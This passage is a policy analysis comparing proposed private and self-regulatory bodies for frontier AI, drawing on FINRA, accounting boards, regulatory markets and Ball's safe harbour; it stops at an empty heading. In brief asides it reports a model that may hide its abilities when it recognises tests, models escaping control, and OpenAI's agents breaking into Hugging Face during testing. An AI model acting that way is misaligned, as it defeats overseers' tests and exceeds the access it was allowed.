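FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and gets most of its funding from their fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's revenue and number of brokers.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one. FINRA files drafts of new rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. The SEC asks for public comments and decides whether to approve them. It can also delete or rewrite FINRA's existing rules, though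 it rarely does.

If FINRA suspects a broker of trading in a customer's account without permission, its examiners can demand the firm's records and question the broker. If the broker contests the charge, a hearing panel decides the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or a permanent ban. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas argues that it does so when an industry is too technical and fast-moving for an ordinary agency. Congress could let an AI agency charge fees, skip slow procedures and pay engineers the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates good ones cost. But it has never given a government regulator all these freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

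FINRA's own record is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects complaints that it is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could use that label for high-risk firms, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, is harder to dismiss. He thinks its fines are too low, and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

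### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, would identify frontier models by what they can do. The Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and update them regularly. Any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, wherever it was developed and whether or not its weights were public. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. This approach is less crude than a computing threshold, but a developer could not be sure whether the rules applied until it had trained the model. It might also train the model to score just below the cutoff.

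At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber, biological and other dangers, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. In effect, each model would then need a licence, although Hassabis does not use the word.

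The developers would advise on the first tests. Later the body would write its own held-out tests, which developers would not see in advance. Developers can train a model to score well on a published benchmark without giving it the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Held-out tests would also reduce the developers' influence over the benchmarks, which Khan worried about in OpenAI's plan.

If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This might be its most valuable power, because no company would have to slow down alone. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* reported in September that the three companies were working on their own body, and that even this would need legislation, partly to protect them from cartel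 accusations.

Google had published a milder version in June, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Developers would attest before each major release that they had followed their own published safety frameworks, and auditors would check their compliance once a year. Developers could respond to the findings before an audit report became final, and the report would go to the industry body in confidence. As with the White House accord's audits, a developer could pass by following a weak framework. Google would move to common standards later, whereas Hassabis would have the body test the models themselves from the start.

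Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of AI companies setting the rules for everyone. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he hoped the body would be operating by the end of 2026, but nobody had created it by early December.

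### What the proposal leaves open

Hassabis's essay is short and omits many of the details that would determine how strong the body is. Thomas, who had proposed an SRO for AI in April, suggests answers to most of the questions the essay leaves open.

| Open question | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Which agency supervises the body? | Federal oversight; no agency named | A new supervisor in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI |
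| Who chooses the board? | Mostly independent members; no method of selection | Developers elect the industry members; independent members need majority support from both groups |
| Who pays? | Mostly the industry; no formula | A levy on providers of computing power, within limits set by law |
| What if a developer disputes a result? | No appeal described | Settlement talks, then a ruling, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and a court |
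| Do the tests cover internal models? | Unclear | Yes |
| How would the rules reach foreign models with public weights? | Same tests; no means of enforcement | American companies could deploy only models on an approved register |
| Who decides on a slowdown? | The body could coordinate one; no trigger given | No procedure, but an antitrust exception for safety coordination |

Having so few members is a problem for both versions. FINRA has thousands, so it can usually anger one without endangering its budget. Thomas would start with developers of models trained on at least 10^26 operations, which only a handful of current models exceed. If five companies shared a budget of $200 million equally, each would pay $40 million, and a dispute with one could put a fifth of the budget at risk. Thomas's levy would spread the cost across everyone who buys computing power, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon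 are among the biggest providers, and they either build frontier models or have invested in companies that do. A minimum budget set by law would probably protect the body better than changing who pays.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. However, each independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors, so the developers could keep out a strict critic. Thomas would require this support because members must respect the board, and he expects rivals to favour enforcement against each other. That is plausible for a rule that mainly hurts one company, but all the developers might oppose a rule that made everyone wait another month.

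The supervisor could put pressure on a lazy board by asking for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and writing one itself if the board's answer was inadequate. This threat works only if the supervisor knows enough to write a decent rule, but CAISI has been in some disarray. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the job.

### The Treasury plan

*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent became involved in AI policy after banks warned that advanced models could threaten the payment systems banks use to send each other money. One of them, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first three months of 2026.

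In July, Eastland and Cook reported that Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Wall Street and Silicon Valley would set safety standards jointly. This could be better than a body run by AI developers alone, because banks would suffer from a cyberattack and so have good reason to want strict tests. They have less reason to spend money on biological risks. The tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

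The SEC has more experience supervising SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical experts and secure facilities to judge cyber or biological threats. By mid-September, Gadinis was describing the Treasury's plan as a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official, without explaining why the earlier account named a different supervisor. The administration had published neither version, so it is hard to tell whether the plan had changed or one account was mistaken.

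The choice of overseer matters even though the president can now dismiss SEC commissioners at will. The SEC has several commissioners and must by law publish FINRA's proposed rules and invite comments before it decides on them. A Treasury official would answer to Secretary Bessent and might not have to follow such a procedure unless Congress required it.

On September 3, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described a FINRA-style body as under consideration. The voluntary accord that Trump signed at the end of that month included no such body. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that Bessent had meanwhile warned a House committee against letting the large laboratories capture their regulation and against exempting them from liability. By late October, the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for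 sweeping legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The Treasury plan therefore looks stalled as of December 2026, although the White House has not publicly rejected it. It could return through the administration's AI task force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the task force, announced on October 4, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due at the start of February 2027.

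### Five problems with copying FINRA

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable. They think its success depends on solving five problems that the proposals leave open.

The first concern is independence, because developers would pay for their own evaluation, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them before the 2008 financial crisis. A board with a public majority helps, but its public members can acquire new interests over time that move the board's priorities away from the public's.

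An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would have to deal with national security, which FINRA has never had to do because examining stockbrokers does not produce state secrets. A test of an AI model might produce a working cyberattack. The body would also have early access to every leading developer's models, so foreign spies would target it. If intelligence agencies took over to protect the secrets, the body could become an extension of them, but if it avoided classified subjects, it might miss the most dangerous abilities.

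Allied governments may not accept verdicts from an American body that American companies fund. Americans who worry about jobs and privacy may not trust a body that examines only cyberattacks and weapons. Talent and access are also scarce, and developers now decide what outside testers may see for each release.

The fifth problem is measurement. Models eventually get top marks on a benchmark, which then cannot distinguish between them, and published results often omit the uncertainty. A certificate for one version of a model goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Hassabis's quarterly updates would deal with benchmarks that have become too easy, but not with changes to a model that has already passed.

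The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose is to divide the work into three jobs with separate organisations and budgets:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- Infrastructure consists of the shared software and equipment for running tests. The developers would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks.
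- Evaluation is the testing itself. Public-interest institutions would do it, for example the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group.

Google could then pay for the computers that run a biological test without influencing the pass mark. Developers would sign agreements that tied several years of funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so they could not quietly withdraw either. The evaluators would publish ratings, give the detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify only the most dangerous technical details. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model.

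Separating the specification writers from the evaluators keeps industry money away from the pass mark, where it could do the most harm. But the writers would then need neutral funding, which is hard to find. Annual funding from Congress would bring back political pressure, and some private donors to AI safety have ties to developers. The split would also make it harder to assign blame if a dangerous model passed, because the evaluators could fault the specification and its writers could fault the tests.

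Another difficulty is that a developer might follow every certified process and still produce a model that can attack a power grid. The article does not settle who could stop such a model or on what evidence, so the three organisations would still need a separate authority with the power to stop it.

### How much power a private body may hold

The Constitution limits what Congress can let a private regulator do. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help the government regulate, but the government must keep the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a law under which producers proposed coal prices and a federal body approved or changed them.

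*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* applied this doctrine to FINRA's harshest penalty. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, to stop misusing customers' funds. It then accused the firm of disobeying and opened a fast-track case to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect immediately, before any SEC review. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, because a private body could have put the firm out of business before any government official looked at the case. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the deadline for seeking review had passed.

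The court let FINRA go ahead with its hearing and did not rule that SROs are unconstitutional in general. The decision was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025. But the ruling is a warning to anyone designing an AI body that could keep a model off the market.

Suppose the Standards Body failed a new model and the developer could not release it. A court might treat this refusal more leniently than Alpine's expulsion because it would not close the company. Still, the developer could lose most of the model's lifetime earnings while waiting for the supervisor's review. Pausing the refusal during the review would satisfy the court in *Alpine*, but the developer could then release a possibly dangerous model, which could do more harm than a brokerage that stays open for a few more months.

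Congress could avoid this choice by banning release until the supervisor had approved the body's result, and giving the supervisor perhaps ten days to decide. The ban would then come from a statute, and a government official would make the final decision. In a more cautious version from the Cato Institute (2026), the SRO could investigate a model and recommend that it lose its safety certification, while a federal agency would review the most important standards.

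Rules raise the same issue as penalties. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law empowering the national horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the authority's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. Thomas would also let the AI supervisor change rules, but only on listed subjects and with published reasons that a court could review.

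The body is therefore less independent of the executive than it first appears. Thomas argues that, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a private board is the best protection still available, because the president cannot dismiss its members. But the president can dismiss the supervisor, who must be able to overrule the board, so a president who wanted a favoured model released could still get it released. The board's staff could still test the model and publish a bad result, which would force the supervisor to overrule the board in public. The statute would need to guarantee the right to publish, which neither Hassabis nor Thomas discusses.

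Even the board's protection from dismissal is not completely secure. Alpine also argued that FINRA's hearing officers exercise government power and should be subject to the constitutional rules for federal officials, but the appeals court did not decide that question. If a later court accepted the argument and extended it to board members, the president might be able to dismiss them as well.

### A standards board modelled on accounting

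Gadinis would avoid a regulator that reports to the White House. He argues that AI companies already have much of the internal review process in place. Microsoft's review office, for example, has considered more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. The companies lack a common written standard and independent auditors who check whether they meet it.

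His model is the international board that writes accounting standards. Accountants' professional bodies founded its predecessor in London in 1973, and for about 25 years it was a kind of club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, separate from the industry that funded it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their positions at other firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who joins the board, but no power over its standards.

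An AI board of this kind would be better protected from any one president than an SRO, because officials could block an appointment but could not rewrite a test or clear a favoured model. If several governments shared the veto, as they do in accounting, the board might also have more credibility in Brussels and London. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) makes a related case, warning that a mass of inconsistent auditing standards could do harm as AI changes and proposing a permanent board to keep standards up to date.

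A board like this could start work without a new law. The White House accord does not specify what the six signatories' auditors must test, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* observes. If all six companies told their auditors to use the board's standard, outsiders could compare the results. Banks, insurers and large customers could refuse to deal with a developer that failed its audit. OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public, and investors might ask for a clean audit first.

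None of these people could stop a release, though. A private board could at most withdraw its approval and explain why. A developer with the best model on the market could ignore the standard and still find customers, and it wouldn't need customers to use a dangerous model internally. It could also leave the scheme after a bad audit.

Governments give accounting standards their force. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use the international standards. In the United States, the law requires public companies to file audited accounts. The SEC, a government agency, recognises the standards of a separate American board, and companies must pay a fee that supports that board. Pressure from the SEC also turned the London club into an independent board.

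Accountants' record of self-regulation is even less encouraging. The Cato Institute recounts that the profession failed to detect or prevent massive fraud, and that Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. An AI standards board would need similar help from the state: a law that requires developers to pass an audit, someone to inspect the auditors, and an agency or court that can block a model if its developer fails the audit.

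## Competing private regulators licensed by government

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that government license several private regulators and require every AI developer to hire one. A developer that disliked one regulator's rules could choose another, which would be impossible under an AI regulator modelled on FINRA because it would have a monopoly. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators. Several American bills now adapt parts of the proposal.

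The proposal dates from December 2019, before ChatGPT, when Clark and Hadfield published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Both had ties to OpenAI at the time, and their main example was an attack on the AI system of a commercial drone. The basic design has hardly changed. But the 2019 paper considered voluntary industry efforts as a possible first step, while the main example in the 2026 article begins with a government deadline and concerns frontier models and biological weapons. The 2026 article also criticises industry standards bodies at length and discusses how China might take part. It adds the EU's AI Act, the Act's code of practice and President Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order, all of which came after an intermediate version published in April 2023.

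### The technical and democratic deficits

One of two faults Hadfield and Clark see in current AI regulation is a technical deficit, meaning a lack of detail about what developers must do. Canada's toy rules are detailed enough. For example, a doll fails if its fabric catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Rules for AI require systems to be "fair" or "robust" without saying how to measure either. Statisticians have many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all.

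Governments usually leave such details to industry standards bodies. This creates the democratic deficit, in which people who do not answer to voters make political choices. Most of the experts who write standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will use them. The public must pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that barred them from sharing copies.

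Private standards worked well for screw threads and steam boilers because everyone agreed that threads should fit and boilers should not explode. People agree much less about how much discrimination to tolerate, or how much risk to accept for faster innovation. AI standards have not settled these questions. Under ISO's management standard for AI, a company sets objectives such as fairness and documents its progress, but it chooses the objectives itself.

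### How a regulatory market would work

In a regulatory market, government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve, and private regulators decide how to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Government licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcomes, and continues to audit them.

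Each developer must hire and pay a licensed regulator. It can choose its regulator and switch later. A developer in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government. A developer that doesn't hire a regulator, or breaks its regulator's rules, faces penalties.

The private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, turn the outcome into technical requirements and compete to find better methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition treats different groups of people alike. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge sample cases. One country might license all seven, while another might not trust the panels. A company that sold in both countries could choose a regulator that both accept and deal with one method of regulation, even if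 the countries set different targets. Hadfield and Clark think this is more realistic than expecting governments, especially those of the United States and China, to agree on common standards.

Competition is also supposed to attract investment. Much of the expertise in testing AI is inside AI companies, and Hadfield and Clark want some of the engineers there to leave and start private regulators with venture capital. A regulator that invented a cheaper or less disruptive test could win more clients. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) considers this competition the key difference between these regulators and FINRA.

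### Why a private regulator is more than an auditor

A private regulator would write the detailed requirements itself, decide how to monitor compliance and act on violations. Its contract with the developer and its authorisation from government would let it collect fines or impose new requirements. An auditor, by contrast, checks a company against a standard that somebody else wrote and reports the findings.

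For example, a private regulator of self-driving cars might demand the data the cars produce and use machine learning to look for dangerous driving. It could order the manufacturer to assess the risk, or build technology that lets the regulator change the cars' algorithms. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord will not have these powers.

These powers would probably face the same constitutional limits as FINRA's, so an American version would need the government to quickly review any ban on a model.

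### From an outcome to a revoked licence

Hadfield and Clark's main example is the risk that a frontier model helps terrorists make a biological weapon. In their proposal, the government announces when it will license red-teaming companies and sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. A licensing agency of experts then judges the applicants. At first it applies the broad principle that a company's tests must justify "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to make certain toxins more easily. The experts decide what "high confidence" means and add more specific requirements or numerical targets as they learn more.

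Suppose the agency licenses three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder employs biologists to question the model, Birch trains another AI system to search for jailbreaks, and Cedar compares how far novices get with and without the model's help. A developer hires Birch, which finds a jailbreak and tells the developer to fix it. After the fix, Birch tests the model again and clears it.

The agency also has to check Birch. Agency scientists test ten models that Birch has cleared and get dangerous instructions from two of them. The agency can then attach conditions to Birch's licence, suspend it or revoke it. If it revokes the licence, Birch loses all its clients, who must sign with Alder or Cedar.

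The law would also have to specify what happens to the other eight models. Withdrawing them all could cut off millions of users because of the regulator's mistakes, but leaving them on sale for months without another test would be reckless. The agency could suspend the two models that failed and give the other developers a few weeks to get a new regulator's approval.

The example does not fully remove the democratic deficit, because the experts would decide how much confidence is enough, and that decision is partly a political judgement about how much risk the public should bear. The legislature could set the acceptable level of risk itself, or at least require the agency to publish and defend the level it chose.

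### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

A developer that chooses and pays its regulator has a reason to pick the one that demands least. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but could not compete by lowering quality, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Hadfield adds that a regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds it has failed. Hadfield accepts that developers might still capture private regulators, but thinks this is probably no more likely than with public ones, which have smaller budgets and lose staff to industry.

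This reply depends on how often the government catches lenient regulators. Suppose a regulator earns $50 million a year by being strict and could earn $70 million by going easy on its clients. Over 20 years, it would earn $1 billion by staying strict. If it were lenient, and the government had a 10% chance each year of catching it and revoking its licence, it would earn about $615 million on average. At 2%, it would earn about $1.16 billion, so a regulator that cared only about money would lower its standards.

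Other proposed safeguards include conflict-of-interest rules to keep regulators independent of developers, competition law to stop regulators from colluding with one another, and a limit on market share to prevent one regulator from dominating. Regulators would also have a reason to report a rival that was cheating to win clients.

Hadfield and Clark also want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, so that regulators have to keep improving. But easy switching helps a developer escape a strict regulator. The law could reduce this danger by requiring the developer to tell the licensing agency why it is switching and by giving the new regulator all of the old one's findings. Random assignment, which Anthropic's framework suggests for evaluators, would stop developers from choosing their regulator. It would also remove most of the reward for inventing a better test, unless the agency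 gave more clients to regulators that performed well.

The small number of frontier developers is a bigger difficulty. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies, but there are only about five frontier developers, so it might have as many regulators to supervise as developers. They also warn that two or three companies could not support a competitive market. With five developers and three regulators, one client could provide half of a regulator's income, and revoking one regulator's licence would leave only two to take over its work. The design is better suited to products that many companies make, such as hiring software.

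### Rare catastrophes

Government must be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. This is easiest when failures are common and visible. If cars under one regulator crash twice as often as similar cars under another, officials will notice within a year or so. Hiring software, too, makes enough decisions for a statistician to check them for discrimination.

A biological attack is different, because a regulator may be dangerously lax for years without one happening. Suppose the models cleared by a strict regulator have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, while those cleared by a lenient regulator have a 1-in-100 chance. The lenient regulator would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for the strict one. The government would therefore learn very little from a clean record. It would have to wait about 300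 years for a 95% chance of seeing the lenient regulator fail even once.

The government would have to judge regulators by something other than catastrophes. Under Hadfield's version of the biological outcome, a model must not raise the risk of a biological weapon above the risk from existing non-AI tools. Researchers could study this by giving a harmless laboratory task to similar groups of novices, some with the model and some without. They would still have to estimate how success at that task relates to the danger of a real attack.

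Officials could also test the regulators directly by giving each one a model with planted weaknesses and counting how many it finds. If a strict regulator finds 90% of such weaknesses and a lenient one finds 60%, then out of 20 planted weaknesses the strict one would find 18 on average and the lenient one 12. Officials would learn much more about the regulators from this than from a decade without an attack. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which government testers try to break into systems that a private regulator has cleared.

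Planted weaknesses can only represent dangers that officials have thought of. A regulator might get very good at finding these weaknesses but still miss a new kind of danger, and a model that recognises tests might hide its abilities from both the regulator and the government. An outcome standard could therefore work reasonably well for known cyber and biological dangers. But it could not yet justify revoking a regulator's licence over loss of control, which has no agreed measurement, unless a model had clearly escaped or disobeyed.

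This requires government scientists who can find what a private regulator missed. Hadfield and Clark concede that government would still need its own experts and enough money for oversight. In April 2024, 33 experts met at a University of Toronto workshop to discuss how to put the idea into practice. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they concluded that governments need clearer goals for safe AI and stronger technical expertise. They also wanted licensing systems, insurance and pilot projects. The institute cites TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company that had an outside firm evaluate its AI customer-service tool. This suggests that companies will pay for outside tests of ordinary products, but no government had licensed the evaluator or set the required outcome.

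### A model of the regulators' incentives

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study when private regulators would invest in good tests. Its model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and a government outside the game sets the regulators' rewards. Each regulator chooses to be high-quality, which costs more, or low-quality. Companies see this choice, then decide whether to develop AI safely always, never, or only under a high-quality regulator.

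The companies race in pairs for a large prize. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Bova and colleagues concentrate on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if companies were safe but competition pushes them to take risks. In their main example from this zone, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% risk of disaster.

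The government could pay private regulators through bounties or "vigilant incentives". A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under vigilant incentives, every regulator receives a payment but loses it if the government discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed.

In the main example, high quality costs a regulator 1 unit, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. A high-quality regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a low-quality one catches none. Their formulas then give these average profits for a regulator:

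| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a low-quality regulator does better in every case. A high-quality regulator deters companies from taking risks, so it has no one to catch and earns no bounty to cover the cost of its better tests. Regulators learn to stop investing in better tests, and companies go back to taking risks. In the long run, companies in the model behave as they would with no regulatory market.

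With vigilant incentives, high quality pays when companies respond to it, as in the last row. The payment also has to be large enough:

minimum payment = extra cost of high quality ÷ (1 − p²)

Here p is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. In the main example p is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. If p were 0.5, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because a low-quality regulator would more often keep its money by luck.

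Under vigilant incentives, many regulators invested in better tests and unsafe behaviour fell, but it did not disappear. When all the companies are safe, a low-quality regulator earns more than a high-quality one, as the first row of the table shows. Some regulators then become complacent, and companies start taking risks again.

Bova and colleagues compared the market with a single government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator deterred all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it did worse overall because it also slowed companies down when the risks were low. Private regulators tended to stop investing in those cases. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer the market when nobody knows how large the risks are. However, they find that excessive regulation matters much less when a disaster would do great harm to outsiders. Such harm is the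 main worry about frontier AI, so by the paper's reasoning, a capable government regulator could be the better choice there.

The model cannot test whether developers would choose lenient regulators, because it assigns companies to regulators. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to a regulator that they thought would judge them favourably. The model also leaves out capture and collusion, and it assumes that the government can discover unsafe behaviour that a private regulator missed, which is the hardest part of oversight when the danger is a rare catastrophe. It also assumes that companies learn by copying successful rivals, which is more plausible for 50 firms than for five well-funded laboratories with their own strategists.

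The result is still useful for designing a licence. If an agency judged regulators by how many violations they found, it would in effect be offering them a bounty, and it might penalise those whose clients behaved best. It should instead look for violations the regulators missed.

### Registration as a foundation

A government has to know which models exist before it can make developers hire regulators for them. Hadfield therefore wants a national registry of frontier models that later regulation can build on. She first published the idea with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to meet a safety standard.

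The registry would give officials some of the expertise they need to license private regulators. They could see what several developers had learned about the same danger and ask why one regulator's tests missed that danger. Hadfield argues that this knowledge would also help governments decide which further rules they need, since leading scientists still disagree about how dangerous the most powerful models are.

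Hadfield would also require business customers to check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a worker has the right to work. Software might do this check every time a customer's program used the model. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the affected models' registration, and customers would have to stop using them.

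This "off-switch" would make registration work much like a model licence, because the government could make it unlawful to sell or use a particular model. The law would need clear grounds for suspension and a fast appeal process, or officials could repeat the secrecy of the Fable 5 shutdown. The switch would also work through customers, so it would not by itself stop a developer from using a model internally.

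### Legal services in England and Wales

The closest precedent in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* is the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Lawyers there used to regulate themselves through their professional bodies. After complaints about capture and weak competition, Parliament passed the Legal Services Act 2007, which created the Legal Services Board. The board approves and supervises the organisations that regulate lawyers directly, using objectives set by the Act.

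Anyone carrying out one of six "reserved" activities, such as representing clients in the higher courts, needs a licence from an approved regulator. The lawyer or law firm pays that regulator's fees, which the board can control. If a regulator seems unlikely to meet the objectives, the board can intervene or seek to cancel its approval. In 2019 there were nine approved regulators for individual lawyers.

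The professional bodies had to separate regulating lawyers from representing them. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, set up the Solicitors Regulation Authority as a separate regulator. An AI law could similarly bar private regulators from lobbying for developers or selling them other services.

The British system provides some evidence that government can supervise several regulators, but less evidence that competition between them improves regulation. Some of the approved regulators grew out of existing professional bodies, and a solicitor cannot simply switch to the barristers' regulator for better terms. Clients can also complain when a lawyer's mistake loses them money or makes them miss a court deadline, and the Legal Services Board can use those complaints to identify a weak regulator. An agency that licensed AI regulators would have to identify a weak one before a model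 from a company that regulator oversaw caused a catastrophe.

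## US state laws: voluntary certification and mandatory audits

Hadfield and Clark propose requiring every developer to hire a private regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts their idea into a voluntary scheme that would protect participating developers from some lawsuits. Legislators in at least four states took up versions of Ball's plan. California and Connecticut have enacted voluntary schemes and Virginia has ordered a study, but none of the three gives developers the protection Ball proposed. Illinois will instead require the largest developers to pay for an audit every year from 2028.

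### Ball's offer to developers

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private certifiers. A developer could choose a certifier, meet that certifier's published standards for safety and security, and undergo an annual audit. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

Tort law, which is mostly state law, lets people sue whoever wrongfully caused them injury or loss. The most common claim against a developer would be negligence, in which the injured person must prove that the developer did not take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

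Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to police misuse. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Judges and juries without technical training would set the first safety standards, case by case. Lawyers would also sue the richest company involved, often the developer, even if a small firm had built a careless product on its model. And only about half of the money that courts award reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. But that comparison supports a compensation fund better than it supports Ball's safe harbour, which would not pay victims.

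The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI.

### How a safe harbour changes a lawsuit

Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak to make a model attack a hospital's computers, which costs the hospital $10 million. Nobody can find the criminal. The developer had known about the jailbreak for a month but had not fixed it.

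Under ordinary tort law, the hospital could recover its $10 million from the developer by proving that a reasonable developer would have fixed the flaw sooner and that this would have prevented the attack. If the developer had Ball's safe harbour, the hospital would have to prove something worse than carelessness, such as recklessness, so it would bear the loss if the delay was an ordinary mistake.

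The developer's incentives change too. Say the fix costs $1 million and cuts the chance of such an attack from 30% to 5%. It then saves an average of $2.5 million in damages, so a developer that expects to pay for the harm should make the fix. A developer with a safe harbour saves nothing in damages and might put it off.

The certifier could change that by requiring prompt fixes. If the certificate spares the developer $50 million a year in claims, the developer will spend $1 million to keep it. A safe harbour can therefore make a developer more or less careful, depending on how good the certifier's standard is and whether the certifier enforces it. These figures also overstate the strength of ordinary tort law, because the hospital might never learn that the developer knew about the jailbreak.

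Ball's remedy for lenient certifiers is to let the commission revoke the licence of any certifier it finds negligent. Every developer that the certifier had approved would lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to expose several well-run companies to lawsuits because of one bad certificate. The hospital would also still get nothing if the revocation applied only to later injuries.

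### California's SB 813

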